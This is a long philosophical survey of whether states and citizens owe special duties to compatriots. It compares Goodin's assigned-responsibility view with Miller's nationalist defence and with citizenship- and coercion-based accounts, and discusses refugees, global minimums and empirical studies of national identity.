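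Few governments would consider this. Whether Goodin has to recommend it depends on what the general duties are, and he says only that everyone has certain duties to help and not to harm. If people owe it to one another to do as much good as they can, the theory is about as demanding as the consequentialism Scheffler objected to. If they owe each other only a basic level of protection, the transfers can stop once everybody has it, and states may apparently spend what remains on their own citizens. The arithmetic above is based on the more demanding interpretation. Goodin's idea of assignment is compatible with either interpretation, so it doesn't determine how much rich states owe.

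### A state that volunteers to become a colony

Goodin's critics argued that if poor states need reconstituting, perhaps one of them should volunteer to become a colony of a richer country, a consequence they thought absurd enough to refute him. He answers that his argument would support this only if the colony's citizens had no very strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really protected and promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. He thinks the idea sounds absurd because people doubt that both conditions would hold, and if they are right, his argument does not support the colony.

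The condition about exploitation is strong, and colonial history gives reason to doubt that a ruler would meet it. The condition about self-government is more controversial. Goodin treats autonomy as an interest to be weighed alongside people's interests in food and medicine. A very strong interest will usually prevail, but a large enough gain in health could outweigh it. Someone who thinks that a people has a right to govern itself will object to this reasoning, even if it never leads to a colony.

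A government could offer up its country to a richer state against the wishes of half the population, and those people probably haven't volunteered. But if nearly everyone wants the union, and the richer state gives the newcomers the same protection and votes as its existing citizens, the arrangement no longer looks much like a colony, and it is hard to see why it would be absurd.

### People without a protector

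On one common view of legal ethics, a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as she can, provided that the other side has a lawyer too. Goodin applies the same condition to states. They may favor their own citizens on the presumption that everyone has a protector, because such favoritism best fulfils everyone's general duties only if that is true.

Refugees and stateless people show that the presumption is false. A refugee's own state may be unable or unwilling to protect him, and a stateless person has no state. Goodin compares them to an acutely ill patient whom a clerical error has left off every doctor's list. The doctors may not walk past his bed on the ground that he isn't their patient. He is the residual responsibility of all of them, and people whom no state effectively protects are likewise the residual responsibility of all states. The mutual-benefit model would require a state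 to turn away refugees who would burden its citizens more than benefit them. Goodin holds that taking them in can never be wrong for that reason, because a state's duties to its own citizens and to refugees have the same source.

If everyone shares a residual responsibility, each may leave it to the others, so that no one acts. Goodin admits that the duty is "imperfect" as against any particular state, meaning that states collectively must give the refugee a home but no single state must. He recognizes the risk and mentions the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when onlookers supposedly left the matter to the police. Later research found that newspapers had exaggerated the onlookers' indifference, but people certainly can excuse themselves from helping because it is someone else's job or because others could help.

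Suppose 1,200 refugees need homes and 12 states of similar size and wealth have equal shares of 100 each. If four states refuse to take anybody, the other eight can take 150 each, or they can take their original 100 and leave 400 people without a home. Goodin holds that back-up responsibilities apply whatever the reason for the default, which suggests that the eight should take 150. They could fairly complain that they are doing other states' work, but it would be odd to direct that complaint at the 400 refugees, who had no part in the refusal.

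Goodin does impose some definite duties on each state. A state may not press its own citizens' claims strongly if this disadvantages people who have no advocate. And states that want to favor their own citizens must ensure that everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who want to swim undisturbed must appoint a lifeguard. This second duty seems to me the better answer to the objection, because it applies to every state that favors its own citizens.

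 A state that neither takes in refugees nor helps to arrange protection for them has lost its justification for putting its own people first.

The 18th-century jurist Emerich de Vattel, whom Goodin cites, went a little further. He held that an exile has a right to live somewhere, and that a state may refuse to admit him only for good and special reasons, such as a real scarcity of resources for its existing members.

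Wringe argues in *Collective Obligations* that groups can have obligations, and that these can give rise to and explain obligations of individuals. If something similar holds for a group of states, their shared duty to house refugees could explain why each state must help work out a scheme for dividing the refugees among them, though the duty alone would not determine how many Denmark must take.

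Rival theories have the same difficulty. As Brooks describes it in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller proposes looking for connections between people in need and particular nations. A nation may have caused the harm, be morally to blame for it, have benefited from it, or be able to help. Miller gives "no algorithm" for weighing these connections and relies on intuition. *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) likewise finds that Miller's account of who should carry out global commitments needs further development. Brooks would add religious organizations such as the Catholic Church to the possible helpers, since they cross borders and already assist the poor. Goodin could welcome them, because his theory gives no reason to prefer states where some other body does the job better.

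### How often priority for compatriots is wrong

Goodin concludes that if responsibilities have been assigned well, giving priority to compatriots is the best way to fulfill everyone's general duties. But he thinks the present assignment is very imperfect, and that giving compatriots priority is now "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

This is hard to reconcile with his advice to let the appointed people do their job in all but the most exceptional cases. If the assignment ordinarily fails, the exceptions would seem to be the usual case. The best solution is probably to apply the two to different decisions. A nurse in a public clinic should go on treating the patients in front of her, while the legislature that funds the clinic should spend more of the national budget abroad. Ministers are in an awkward position because they both carry out their state's assignment and help decide what it should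 be.

"Ordinarily" is also a factual claim, and Goodin's article offers little evidence for it. He doesn't measure how many people lack effective protection, or how much good rich states could do for them. Some states are clearly too poor to look after their people, but that doesn't show that most decisions to favor compatriots are wrong. Many of those decisions, such as repairing a local road, may make no difference to anyone's protection abroad.

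### Loyalty for the wrong reason

If a woman visited her father in hospital every day and told him that she came because elderly people do best when one well-informed person is responsible for each of them, he would be right to feel hurt. Many people would say that Goodin similarly gives the wrong reason for favoring compatriots, even if he is correct about whom a state should help.

Seven explains the disagreement with the case of two brothers. Miller can treat their being brothers as the final source of what one owes the other, whereas Goodin has to derive the duty from something else, such as the efficiency of having families look after their members. Pettit and Goodin say in *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) that in common-sense morality a special duty binds only the agent who has it. On the assigned responsibility model, everyone else must be ready to take over if that agent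 fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations presents the general difficulty as one for consequentialism, which cannot accommodate agent-relative reasons, including genuinely special obligations.

The two levels of decision provide part of an answer. During a rescue, a lifeguard should be thinking about the swimmer, and he can care about her a great deal without believing that his duty is basic. People who act on their loyalties need not be thinking about the theory that explains why those loyalties are good to have. Knight's *In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* similarly argues against Miller that cosmopolitanism, broadly the view that every human being is of equal moral concern, can accommodate many special obligations to compatriots.

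Goodin also doubts that shared nationality is much like a family tie. He thinks the best arguments for partiality concern people's need to build a sense of self around their attachments to particular people and projects. These arguments apply most strongly to personal relationships and only weakly, if at all, to the impersonal link between compatriots, most of whom never meet. A patient would lose something if her daughter visited out of administrative duty, but she would have no complaint if the tax office processed her refund for that reason.

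That reply works better for tax refunds than for wars. Seven notes that people die for their countries, and that universalist reasoning seems unable to explain why. Goodin can say that such feelings are useful, and that institutions should respect them where they exist. He thinks he and Miller largely agree on that practical point. But he complains that Miller gives no reason why anyone should have national feelings, or why those who have them should not extend them to the whole world.

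The disagreement would matter in practice if another body could do a state's job better. Suppose a foreign agency could run Sweden's clinics slightly more effectively, and Swedish patients did not mind. Once the agency took over, Goodin would say Swedes had no special duty of care left to perform, except as a back-up. Someone who believes in a basic tie among compatriots would say Swedes still owed one another something they could not hand over to the agency.

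## Miller's case for duties among fellow nationals

Miller accepts the basic tie among compatriots that Goodin rejects. In his 1988 article he admitted that few people outside philosophy would find his view surprising, since governments do not hesitate to set up welfare schemes for Americans or Britons alone. He thought it needed a defence because the leading ethical theories were universalist. Universalists consider people apart from their local connections and ask what each of us owes to human beings in general.

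In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller opposed universalism with what he calls ethical particularism. As Seven explains it, a particularist treats relations between people as part of the basic subject matter of ethics. People already have families, friends and communities when they begin to reason morally, and some principles apply directly to those ties. A particularist need not accept every demand a family or nation makes. Miller objected that universalism separates what a person ought to do from who she takes herself to be. He also objected that it requires her to act on abstract reasoning without much help from love, pride or shame, which he thought most people are not heroic enough to do.

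Even if both complaints are fair, they don't show that nationality in particular creates duties. A particularist might recognize duties to friends and none to the other 60 million people in the country, so Miller needed a test for which ties create duties.

### Three conditions

Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, supplied one. His argument has this structure:

1. A group gives its members special duties to one another if it is intrinsically valuable, it is not inherently unjust, and those duties are integral to the relationships within it.
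2. Nations are intrinsically valuable.
3. Nations are not inherently unjust.
4. Special duties are integral to the relationship among fellow nationals.
5. So fellow nationals have special duties to one another.

Friendship passes the test. It is worth having for more than the favors friends do each other. People who would not help each other in trouble would hardly be friends, so the duty to help is part of the relationship. Two friends may rob a bank together, but nothing about friendship requires it. Seven notes that a criminal gang fails the test because it is inherently immoral.

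Miller thinks nations pass this test. He says their members share a homeland and a public culture, as well as the mutual belief and the history in his definition. He doesn't think of the nation as a mutual-benefit society, because members don't check whether the taxes they pay match the benefits they receive. They do expect others to help them in turn, but only loosely.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition. In a 1996 essay that Seven quotes, Miller included such duties in his definition of a nation, whose members must regard each other as having "special obligations". A population that recognized no such obligations would not be a counterexample, because it would not be a nation in his sense. But the argument then depends mostly on the claim that nations are valuable.

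The conclusion is also weaker than it may look. It leaves open how strong the duties are and whether they involve money, so even a duty to stand for the national anthem would satisfy it.

### Valued and valuable

Miller recognizes that people can value something that has no value. According to *Duties to nations*, an unsigned draft handout on his argument, he seems to respond with the principle that if people experience something as intrinsically valuable, they have some justification for thinking that it is, unless a compelling argument shows that the experience misleads them. Members of nations experience their membership this way. *Duties to nations* points out that the principle would justify many claims about value. It also suggests that the alternative might be David Hume's view that we merely project value onto the world, which would leave even persons without intrinsic value.

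There seems to be a middle position, which is to trust such experiences in general but discount them where people would probably have had them even if the relationship had no value. McMahan describes experiments in which researchers told people, sometimes falsely, that they tended to overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. This was enough to make them favor other supposed overestimators. If people warm to one another this easily, warmth among millions of fellow nationals is weak evidence that their relationship has value. McMahan adds that a national culture tends to produce both a certain character in its members and their admiration for that character.

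Miller also argues that compatriots can enjoy the other benefits of solidarity only if they believe their association is valuable for its own sake. This may well be right, but it gives us a reason to encourage the belief rather than to think it true. Similarly, a patient's trust in her doctor may speed her recovery even if the doctor is a fraud.

Miller can fairly ask his critics what besides the experience of people who have friends could show that friendship is valuable. But unlike friends, most compatriots never meet.

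### Imagined communities and drowning children

In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller reports the philosopher Nils Holtug's objection that people have personal relations with only a tiny fraction of their compatriots, so an argument that might work for a small face-to-face community does not extend to a nation.

Miller replies that critics confuse an imaginary community with an imagined one. The members of an imaginary community think they share beliefs and values, but they have only their territory in common. If France were such a community, two French people would be no more alike than a French person and an Afghan. In an imagined community the similarities are real, but schools and other institutions have to keep producing them. Miller accepts that nations are imagined communities. For the cover of *On Nationality* he chose a picture of children in Alsace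 in 1918 learning to think of France, not Germany, as their homeland. He thinks such teaching is acceptable if the national identity stays open to debate and all sections of the community have an adequate chance to shape it. Under those conditions, he argues, the good effects of a national community, especially its support for democracy and social justice, justify maintaining it.

This last step appeals to consequences, which is odd in an argument that nations have intrinsic value, but the two can fit together. Good consequences might justify creating a national community, and the community might then generate duties of its own, just as a couple who met because their parents wanted to merge two farms may still love each other. Goodin could accept that good consequences might justify creating the community, though, because he already allows that people's feelings for one another can be a good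 reason to put them in the same state.

Holtug also offers a case in which two children need rescuing and there is time to save only one. He thinks it would be obscene to ask their nationality before choosing, and indecent to let nationality decide if one already knew it. Learning that one child was in poorer health, and so needed help more urgently, would be different.

Miller answers that Holtug would presumably let a rescuer choose her own child, so Holtug must object to something about nationality in particular. Miller suspects that Holtug reduces nationality to its cultural markers. If Swedes shared only a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, Miller says, it would be bizarre to save a Swede first. But he thinks having a national identity means being committed to a group of people and expecting them to return the commitment. A Swede who rescues a fellow Swede first recognizes someone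 he has a relationship with, and who he expects would follow the same rule if their positions were reversed.

This argument fits two adults better than it fits Holtug's case, because a four-year-old has not committed herself to anyone and has no rule about whom to rescue. Her future commitment would not distinguish her from a foreign child whom a Swedish family was about to adopt, since that child would grow into it too. An expectation of reciprocity also cannot justify the rule by itself. If the members of a golf club all agreed to rescue one another first, each could expect the same from the rest, but it would still be a terrible rule. Miller has to add that the national relationship, unlike the club, is valuable enough to support such a priority, which Holtug denies.

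A more cautious defender might say that nationality matters for pensions and hospitals but not for rescues. This seems more plausible, although some hospital budgets also determine who is rescued.

Miller uses another example to answer Holtug's suggestion that everyone has a reason of fixed strength to help a person in need, whatever their relationship. Ismail is badly malnourished in a refugee camp in Mogadishu, and a donation would feed him. Before deciding how strong his reason to donate is, Miller would want to know who caused Ismail's condition, whether others are likely to help, whether any of them has a special obligation to, and whether the money could do more elsewhere. He concludes that the strength of the reason depends on many facts about relationships. But an impartial donor would ask several of these questions too, since the donation does less good if someone else is about to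 feed Ismail. To show that nationality matters, Miller would need a case in which the good done stays the same and only the relationship changes. He says only that the example shows compatriot ties *might* be a reason.

### Between family and race

McMahan places nationality between two relations about which most people have firm views. Nearly everyone thinks that parents may, and often must, favor their children, and nearly everyone condemns favoring one's own race, except perhaps among people who face discrimination together. Many people are ambivalent about favoring their own nation. Nationalists like to compare it to favoring one's family, and their opponents compare it to racism, but McMahan thinks neither analogy is close.

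He looks for something fellow nationals share that might ground duties among them. Some similarities obviously don't matter, and others may matter slightly. He ranks a shared love of *Star Trek* above shared support for the Chicago Bulls, because the first reveals more of a person's character, while a Bulls fan who moves to Houston may soon switch to the Rockets. But no set of values or virtues belongs to every member of a nation and to nobody else. Racists have the same problem, since they treat physical features as signs of a character that many members of the race lack and many outsiders have. Because of upbringing, nationality is a somewhat better guide to character than race, but still an imperfect one.

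Even a perfect match would not establish the duties Miller defends. McMahan imagines two philosophers who both value rational argument. Perhaps they may favor each other a little, but they don't have to, and a genuine obligation would not disappear if one of them converted to mysticism. So shared values could at most permit a limited partiality. Someone defending a prerogative instead of a duty might welcome this result, since a prerogative permits partiality without requiring it. But the permission would be small, and it would belong to individuals who share the values.

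Miller has a partial answer, because he holds that a nation consists of mutual commitment as well as shared features. McMahan, whose essay went to press too early to discuss *On Nationality*, appeals instead to fair play and gratitude. He argues that fellow nationals benefit from one another's efforts and so owe something in return. He thinks they also owe a debt to the nation itself, which gave them their language, much of their education and many of their values. They owe this debt even if the nation is no better than its neighbors, just as people can owe gratitude to unremarkable parents. McMahan concludes that these duties of fair play and gratitude are not really associative duties.

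This avoids the problem of strangers, but it changes who has a claim to help. On McMahan's account, people owe gratitude to the nation and help individual members because doing so helps the nation flourish. Restoring a cathedral might then repay the debt better than treating 10 elderly patients. Fair play doesn't obviously give the patients a claim either if they have never been able to contribute much. Miller's version has an advantage here because he thinks members owe help to one another.

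McMahan is more helpful to Miller on whether nations are inherently unjust. McMahan worries that national pride may depend on looking down on other nations. But he notes that aristocratic families and clans once boasted of their superiority and fought over territory, whereas most Western families today do neither and their members are still intensely loyal to one another. He hopes that nations can change in the same way, which would mean that hostility to outsiders is not inherent in belonging to a nation.

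A relationship can be just in itself and still have unfair effects. If the citizens of a rich country owe one another more than they owe outsiders, a person born in a poor country is disadvantaged twice, because her compatriots have little to give her and people who have plenty put their own compatriots first. Miller's condition about injustice does not cover this problem, since it concerns only the relationship itself, so he has to address it through separate duties to foreigners.

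### Members who reject the nation

In a 2011 issue of *Theoria*, Richard Child argued that a theory like Miller's cannot justify what states actually do. He criticizes statism, the view that demanding principles of equality apply only among citizens of the same state. Child accepts that associative duties could explain why members of a national community should follow such principles. But he argues that the theory does not show that anyone has a duty to become or remain a member. He concludes that if citizens may reject their national membership, the state lacks a justification for forcing them to comply.

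Two surgeons in Glasgow who earn the same salary get the same tax bill, even if one feels British and the other thinks nationality is nonsense. Miller's argument seems to explain only why the one who feels British should pay it.

Miller could say that birth alone binds people to a nation. McMahan finds an extreme version of that idea in an Agatha Christie story, whose heroine loses all sympathy for a captured German spy when she learns that the spy was English by birth. But he points out that nobody thinks Einstein was a traitor for helping the United States against the Nazis. If a person can leave a nation by emigrating, it is not clear why he can't also leave it by ceasing to identify with it. One difference is that the emigrant no longer uses the country's roads and hospitals, which matters, but as a consideration of fair play rather than national identity.

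The comparison with families looks more promising. A man who dislikes his family and never calls may still owe something to his sick mother, and perhaps the surgeon who rejects Britishness also has duties she doesn't feel. But Miller makes nations depend on what their members believe about one another, whereas a mother remains a mother whatever her son believes. A nation can survive a few dissenters, but this doesn't show that the dissenters belong to it. It may be easier to explain why both surgeons should pay the tax without appealing to nationality, since they live under the same laws and institutions.

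### Whether an unchosen tie can matter

Many cosmopolitans object to national priority because nobody chooses where to be born. They say nationality is "morally arbitrary" and should not affect how well a person's life goes. Miller thinks this confuses two meanings of the phrase. A feature can be arbitrary because the person did not choose it, or because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he gives the example of people born with disabilities. They did not choose their greater needs, yet virtually everyone thinks those needs should affect what they get. So the fact that nationality is unchosen does not show that it is irrelevant.

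Knight accepts that this defeats the usual version of the argument and offers a better one. On his version, it is wrong for people to end up unequally advantaged because of things they are not responsible for. This allows giving a disabled person extra resources, since they are meant to make her as well off as others. He starts from the widely shared belief that nobody should be worse off because of race or sex. He claims that such disadvantage is wrong because people are not responsible for their race or sex. It follows that nobody should be worse off because of anything they are not responsible for, which usually includes their nationality.

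Knight admits that the claim about responsibility is the most controversial part. A hospital that refused to treat anyone with dark skin would be no less racist if its victims could have taken a pill to change their skin color. Knight considers a similar problem about chosen religious beliefs, and answers that a belief should affect a person's share only through what it leads her to do, such as working less hard. The same answer would apply to the pill case, but it suggests that responsibility is not all that makes discrimination wrong.

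Knight mainly objects that Miller begs the question. Miller's 2007 case for special obligations begins with a missing child. Her disappearance is equally bad whoever her parents are, and the police should search as hard for her as for any other child. But her father has an overwhelming reason to spend all his time looking, and people in her village have a stronger reason to help than people elsewhere. Knight replies that Goodin could say all this too. A community that wants to protect children has good reason to give parents and neighbors most of the work, because they search more thoroughly than strangers only following orders.

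Knight argues that Miller can challenge cosmopolitanism only if fellow nationals owe each other duties that do not derive from general duties, are among the first priorities of justice, and are extensive enough to conflict with what people owe to foreigners. Knight thinks Miller simply assumes that such duties exist.

Miller's older argument against Goodin, in *On Nationality*, starts from average annual incomes, which he gave as $24,000 in Sweden and $120 in Somalia. With a gap that large, general duties could hardly require Swedes to look after Swedes first and leave needy Somalis to other Somalis. If Swedes have the duties to one another that most people think they have, those duties must therefore be basic rather than derived from general ones. Knight accepts this conditional claim but denies that Swedes have these duties. Perhaps they owe one another only expressions of solidarity, or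 service as jurors and witnesses in Swedish courts, which need not compete with feeding people in Somalia.

Knight is right that Miller has not refuted cosmopolitanism, but the case of the missing child may show more than Knight allows. If strangers with drones could search far better than her father, he should let them lead, but it would still seem wrong for him to go home and watch television. This suggests that his reason to care about the search is not just that fathers search well. The case does not show whether anything similar holds between two Swedes who have never met, so the step from family to nation still needs an argument.

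In his reply to Holtug, Miller claims less than he did in 2007. He hopes to show only that his position is coherent and broadly fits our considered judgments, and he accepts that the two sides may reach an impasse if they also disagree about those judgments. Knight is in a similar position. He says it is plausible, "especially to cosmopolitans", that Swedes have no special duty to support other Swedes financially, but someone who starts from the ordinary view of welfare states will not find it plausible.

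### Does national identity support redistribution?

Miller's claim that nations help to sustain democracy and social justice is testable. Lenard and Miller (2017), in *Trust and National Identity*, describe an assumed causal chain in which a shared identity builds trust, and trust leads citizens to support democracy and comply with the policies that social justice needs. Governments have acted on this assumption by teaching citizenship in schools and testing immigrants on the national culture. Breidahl (2022), in *Can we trust the natives*, also cites the posters of "British values" that British schools must display and Denmark's official canons of literature and design.

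*Testing the national identity argument* (Miller and Ali, 2013) reviews the empirical research for and against this idea. It separates studies that compare the strength of identity in different countries from studies that compare individuals within one country. The two kinds of study can give opposite results. In a hypothetical example, 80% of people in country A feel strongly attached to it and 70% support redistribution, while in country B the figures are 60% and 50%. National identity seems to increase support for redistribution. Yet within each country, strongly attached people might support redistribution less than others do, and A might be more generous because of its history or its electoral system.

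Miller and Ali also divided national identity into four dimensions: attachment to the nation, pride in it, whether a person's patriotism is critical or uncritical, and whether she thinks of the nation in civic or cultural terms. They found that these correlate only weakly and affect support for social justice and the welfare state in different ways. So a survey that measures only pride may reveal little about attachment, and a government that wants to strengthen national identity must decide which dimension to strengthen. Drawing on case studies of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, they suggest that the relationship between identity and social justice varies between societies. A balance between how strong an identity is and how many people it includes seems to matter most.

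This is much weaker than the general claim that social justice needs a shared national identity, even though Miller himself is a co-author. The variation is understandable, since patriots may want to pay for a public health service where people regard it as a national achievement, but may prefer lower taxes where people take pride in self-reliance.

Miller wants every section of the community to help shape the national identity, but this inclusiveness may also lead some existing members to trust the state less. McLaren (2019), in *Immigration, national identity and political trust in European democracies*, combined opinion surveys with data on how far European countries' policies incorporate immigrants. People who had an exclusive idea of the nation but lived under relatively welcoming policies tended to trust their political systems least. However, McLaren studied trust in political systems,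 not trust in fellow citizens or willingness to pay for their benefits, and a correlation of this kind cannot establish that the policies caused the distrust.

Better evidence on whether national feeling makes people more willing to fund hospitals would not settle Miller's argument with Goodin. If it does, Goodin can treat that as a useful fact when assigning responsibilities. If it doesn't, Miller loses his reason for teaching the children of Alsace to be French, but he could still say that existing nations are valuable to their members.

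### What foreigners can still claim

Miller thinks everyone's claims deserve equal consideration, but he denies that this requires worldwide equality. One reason he gives in his reply to Holtug is that people in different cultures have no common measure of how well off they are. In a 2007 Pew survey, 76% of Mexicans and 65% of Americans reported high satisfaction with their lives, although incomes were about four times higher in the United States. If equality meant equal happiness, there would be no case for sending money to Mexico. Another reason is that nations make different choices. If one country limits its growth to protect the environment and another does not, children in the two countries will start life unequal, and the only way to prevent this is to stop countries from making such choices.

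He therefore defends a global minimum of basic human rights. Holtug tests this by imagining a society that discovers a vitamin that extends life to 400 years. The society could easily share it but refuses, because people elsewhere already have decent lives. Miller answers that the discovery would change our idea of a normal human life, and so raise the minimum. This avoids the conclusion that the society may refuse, but it makes the minimum depend partly on what other people have. Ordinary medical progress in rich countries might then raise the minimum too, and so increase what foreigners can claim. John Pearson, in the same issue of *Theoria* as Child, argues that the minimum is too low in any case, because some people would still lack a minimally decent life even if everybody met the obligations Miller recognizes.

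In 2005 Miller divided the duty to respect human rights into four duties that differ in their force against domestic claims. An AI-generated abstract of the 2005 article in an online bibliography suggests roughly this order, though it may simplify his view:

1. A state must not violate foreigners' basic rights itself. This duty is strictly impartial, and even large benefits to compatriots do not justify breaking it.
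2. It should provide resources that people need to enjoy their basic rights, but may give extra weight to its own members.
3. It should protect people against violations by others, and may again give extra weight to its own members.
4. It should help outsiders when those responsible for them have failed. This duty is comparatively weak, and social justice at home generally comes first.

No single compatriot weight, k, could represent all four duties. Even k = 1 is too lax for the first, since it would apparently let a state poison 10 foreigners to save 200 citizens. For the second and third, k can be greater than 1, but it is unclear by how much. Gillian Brock's *What do we owe others as a matter of global justice* (2008) also finds the strength of Miller's positive duties to foreigners unclear. The fourth duty looks more like a rule of priority than a weight.

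Which duty applies then matters a great deal. In the earlier example, a ministry can treat 10 citizens or vaccinate 200 people abroad. If the vaccinations count as providing basic resources, 200 lives might outweigh 10 even after the ministry favors its own citizens. But if the vaccinations are needed because a foreign government has neglected its clinics, they seem to fall under the fourth duty, and the 10 citizens may come first if social justice requires their treatment. The people who need the vaccine could reasonably ask why their own government's neglect should weaken their claim.

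Miller also recognizes a duty to deal fairly with other nations. A tariff might save jobs in a poor steel town while breaking fair terms of trade with a still poorer country. According to the same abstract, he regards such conflicts between fairness abroad and justice at home as real dilemmas that no simple rule can settle.

### When another state has failed

Miller (2007) says more about the fourth duty in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, which considers large-scale violations of basic rights, such as the rights to life, food and health. His starting point is close to Goodin's. Everyone shares a general responsibility to protect these rights, but it becomes effective only when particular agents are given particular people to protect. Each person's own state has this responsibility first, and if that state fails, somebody has to assign it to outsiders. Miller even uses the example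 of rescuers who get in one another's way in the water. So he accepts something like assigned responsibility for basic rights, and his main disagreement with Goodin is about what compatriots owe one another beyond those rights.

They disagree more about the burden of stepping in. Miller points out that people usually think the duty to rescue a stranger applies only when the burden on the rescuer is reasonable. He finds it helpful to suggest that rescuers should accept the kind of risk they already run in daily life, for instance when they drive. Stopping a civil war can impose a far greater burden, most of it on a few soldiers. Volunteer agencies cannot stand up to a murderous government. Citizens might reasonably sign a binding agreement to help after floods and famines, since disasters could strike them too and the expense is moderate, but they would not promise in advance to fight in other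 people's civil wars. Miller concludes that states must keep the right to decide case by case.

Miller calls the result a "protection gap". The victims can legitimately demand protection, but everyone who might protect them can legitimately refuse because the burden is too great, either in itself or compared with what others are bearing. If 12 states should each take 100 refugees and four refuse, Goodin's idea of residual responsibility suggests that the other eight should take 150 each. On Miller's view, they could apparently stop at 100 and leave 400 people without a home, at least if taking more would be burdensome.

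For Goodin, a state may favor its own citizens only if everyone has a protector, so states that leave some people without one lose their justification for favoring their own. Miller instead bases national priority on the tie among members, which does not weaken when people elsewhere have no protector. He can regret that they have none without thinking that this makes domestic spending wrong.

Miller's argument about cost is much stronger for soldiers than for money. A state that sends troops may be asking some of its citizens to die. If 30 million taxpayers share the cost of a $300 million vaccination campaign, each pays $10 on average, and few would notice. By Miller's standard of reasonable cost, it would be hard to refuse such a campaign just because another government should have paid for it. He could still put social justice at home first, but he would have to show that the $10 was needed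 there.

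## Defences based on shared citizenship and institutions

The two surgeons in Glasgow disagree about whether they belong to a British nation, but they obey the same laws and depend on the same police and hospitals. Several philosophers think this shared political life can explain what compatriots owe one another without appealing to nationhood. Some base these obligations on the relationship among citizens, others on what a state does to people or takes from them. If their arguments work, they show that a state has obligations to those who live under it, but this does not by itself show that it may prefer its own citizens.

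### Citizens as equals

Andrew Mason (1997), in *Special obligations to compatriots*, argues that citizenship is valuable for its own sake. A citizen belongs, as an equal, to a body that has a great deal of control over her life, and she can help decide what it does. Few other groups offer this combination. Members of a chess club have equal votes, for example, but the club has little control over their lives. For Mason, special duties are part of the relationship between citizens, as they are in a friendship. He holds that citizens should take part in public life and give priority to one another's needs. Unlike nationality in Miller's account, citizenship doesn't require a common culture.

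Seglow defends a similar view against the objection that most citizens are strangers. Soldiers, churchgoers and trade unionists also know only some of their fellow members, but their roles let them do things together. Citizens likewise act together when they vote, serve on juries, pay taxes and recycle their rubbish. He admits that these ties are thinner than family ties, and that other duties may outweigh the duties they create.

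It is hard to justify priority for citizens' needs by appeal to their equal standing. Equal standing plausibly requires votes, fair courts, decent schools and enough income that nobody has to defer to a landlord. A citizen whom the health ministry leaves to die might say that she hardly feels like an equal. But if her complaint is that the ministry treated other citizens who had the same illness, it is a reason to treat citizens alike, which the ministry could do without putting them all ahead of foreigners.

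Brighouse and Swift partly support Mason's argument, because they think the most plausible benefits of nationality are really benefits of political association. But they also point out that, even if a relationship is valuable and people must favor one another to enjoy it, arguments of this kind must still explain why people may secure it for themselves instead of helping others to have it. If equal citizenship is valuable, the money a state spends on it at home might do more to promote it in a country where judges take bribes.

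### Good that people have done together

Hurka (1997), in *The justification of national partiality*, argues that a shared history of producing good makes it appropriate for people to care more about one another than about outsiders, and asks how far members of a nation share such a history. Two doctors who ran a field hospital during a cholera outbreak, for example, may rightly care about each other for the rest of their lives, even though their patients got the benefits and neither doctor owes the other anything. The view therefore differs from McMahan's appeal to fair play.

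Hurka writes about nations, but citizens can build up the kind of shared history he describes by maintaining courts, hospitals and a free government, whether or not they share a culture. This history also helps distinguish partiality toward compatriots from partiality toward one's race, since people of the same skin color may not have done anything together.

Citizens differ, however, in how much they have contributed to their country's institutions. Most living Britons were born after the National Health Service opened in 1948. Many have since worked in it or paid for it, but a 19-year-old has barely begun to do either. If she shares in the credit for what her grandparents built, Hurka's account seems to rely on descent or national identity. If she doesn't, a foreign nurse with a long career in British hospitals has a stronger tie to other Britons than she does. People also produce good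 across borders, as American and Soviet scientists did when they helped to eradicate smallpox. Hurka can reply that such ties vary in strength, but then they won't closely match the division between citizens and foreigners.

Davis argues in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* that some relationships, including shared nationality, give reasons for partiality only in certain contexts or for certain goods. Colleagues, for example, might owe one another help with a deadline but not with a mortgage. If citizenship works this way, it could justify a national pension scheme without justifying priority for citizens when lives are at stake.

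### What a state owes the people it coerces

Blake (2001), in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy*, starts from the liberal concern that people should be able to run their own lives. A state limits people's options by threatening to punish them if they break its laws, so it owes each of them a justification that they could not reasonably reject. The worst off could reject an arrangement if another would have left them better off. This leads Blake to something like John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Blake holds that a state should still relieve absolute deprivation abroad, such as hunger, but need not consider how foreigners' incomes compare with those of its own people.

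Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of Global Justice*, adds the condition that people subject to a state's laws are also supposed to be their joint authors. The state acts in their name and expects them to accept its decisions even when they disagree. Since they had no choice about joining, it owes them a special justification for arbitrary inequalities. Nagel calls the resulting duties associative, but they come from what the state imposes on people and asks of them, not from the value of their relationship with one another.

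Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests on Nagel's behalf why it matters so much that the state acts in people's names. Suppose that thousands of shoppers buy cheap imported shoes and a town's shoemakers lose their incomes. No shopper has done anything wrong, and the shoppers have no way of making decisions as a group. If an inequality can be unjust only when somebody is responsible for it, this one may not be unjust. A state, by contrast, has procedures for making and enforcing decisions, so it can be responsible for the inequalities that its rules allow. Its citizens share that responsibility because it acts for them.

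Miklosi rejects the assumption that an injustice can exist only if someone is responsible for it. He also argues that, even if the assumption is true, standards of justice should apply to the whole system of states and not to each state separately. The second objection seems particularly serious because governments jointly uphold the rules that give one country control of an oil field and leave its neighbor with none.

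Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, finds a gap in both Blake's argument and Nagel's. Poor people need police and courts to have any control over their lives, so they have good reason to accept the state's coercion even if nobody offers them economic equality. Klosko says that distributive justice functions in Blake's argument "almost as a bribe". This seems a little unfair, because a poor tenant can agree that there should be police and still ask why they enforce these property laws instead of others that would leave her better off.

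### Paying for public goods

Andrea Sangiovanni's *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007) argues that citizens and residents have duties of justice to one another because together they sustain a state that provides security and a stable system of property. Everyone needs these things to plan a life, and Sangiovanni holds that those who provide them are entitled to a fair return. To show that these duties do not depend on coercion, he imagines a state that loses its means of enforcement in a terrorist attack, but whose people go on obeying the law and paying their taxes. He argues that they would still have duties of justice to one another.

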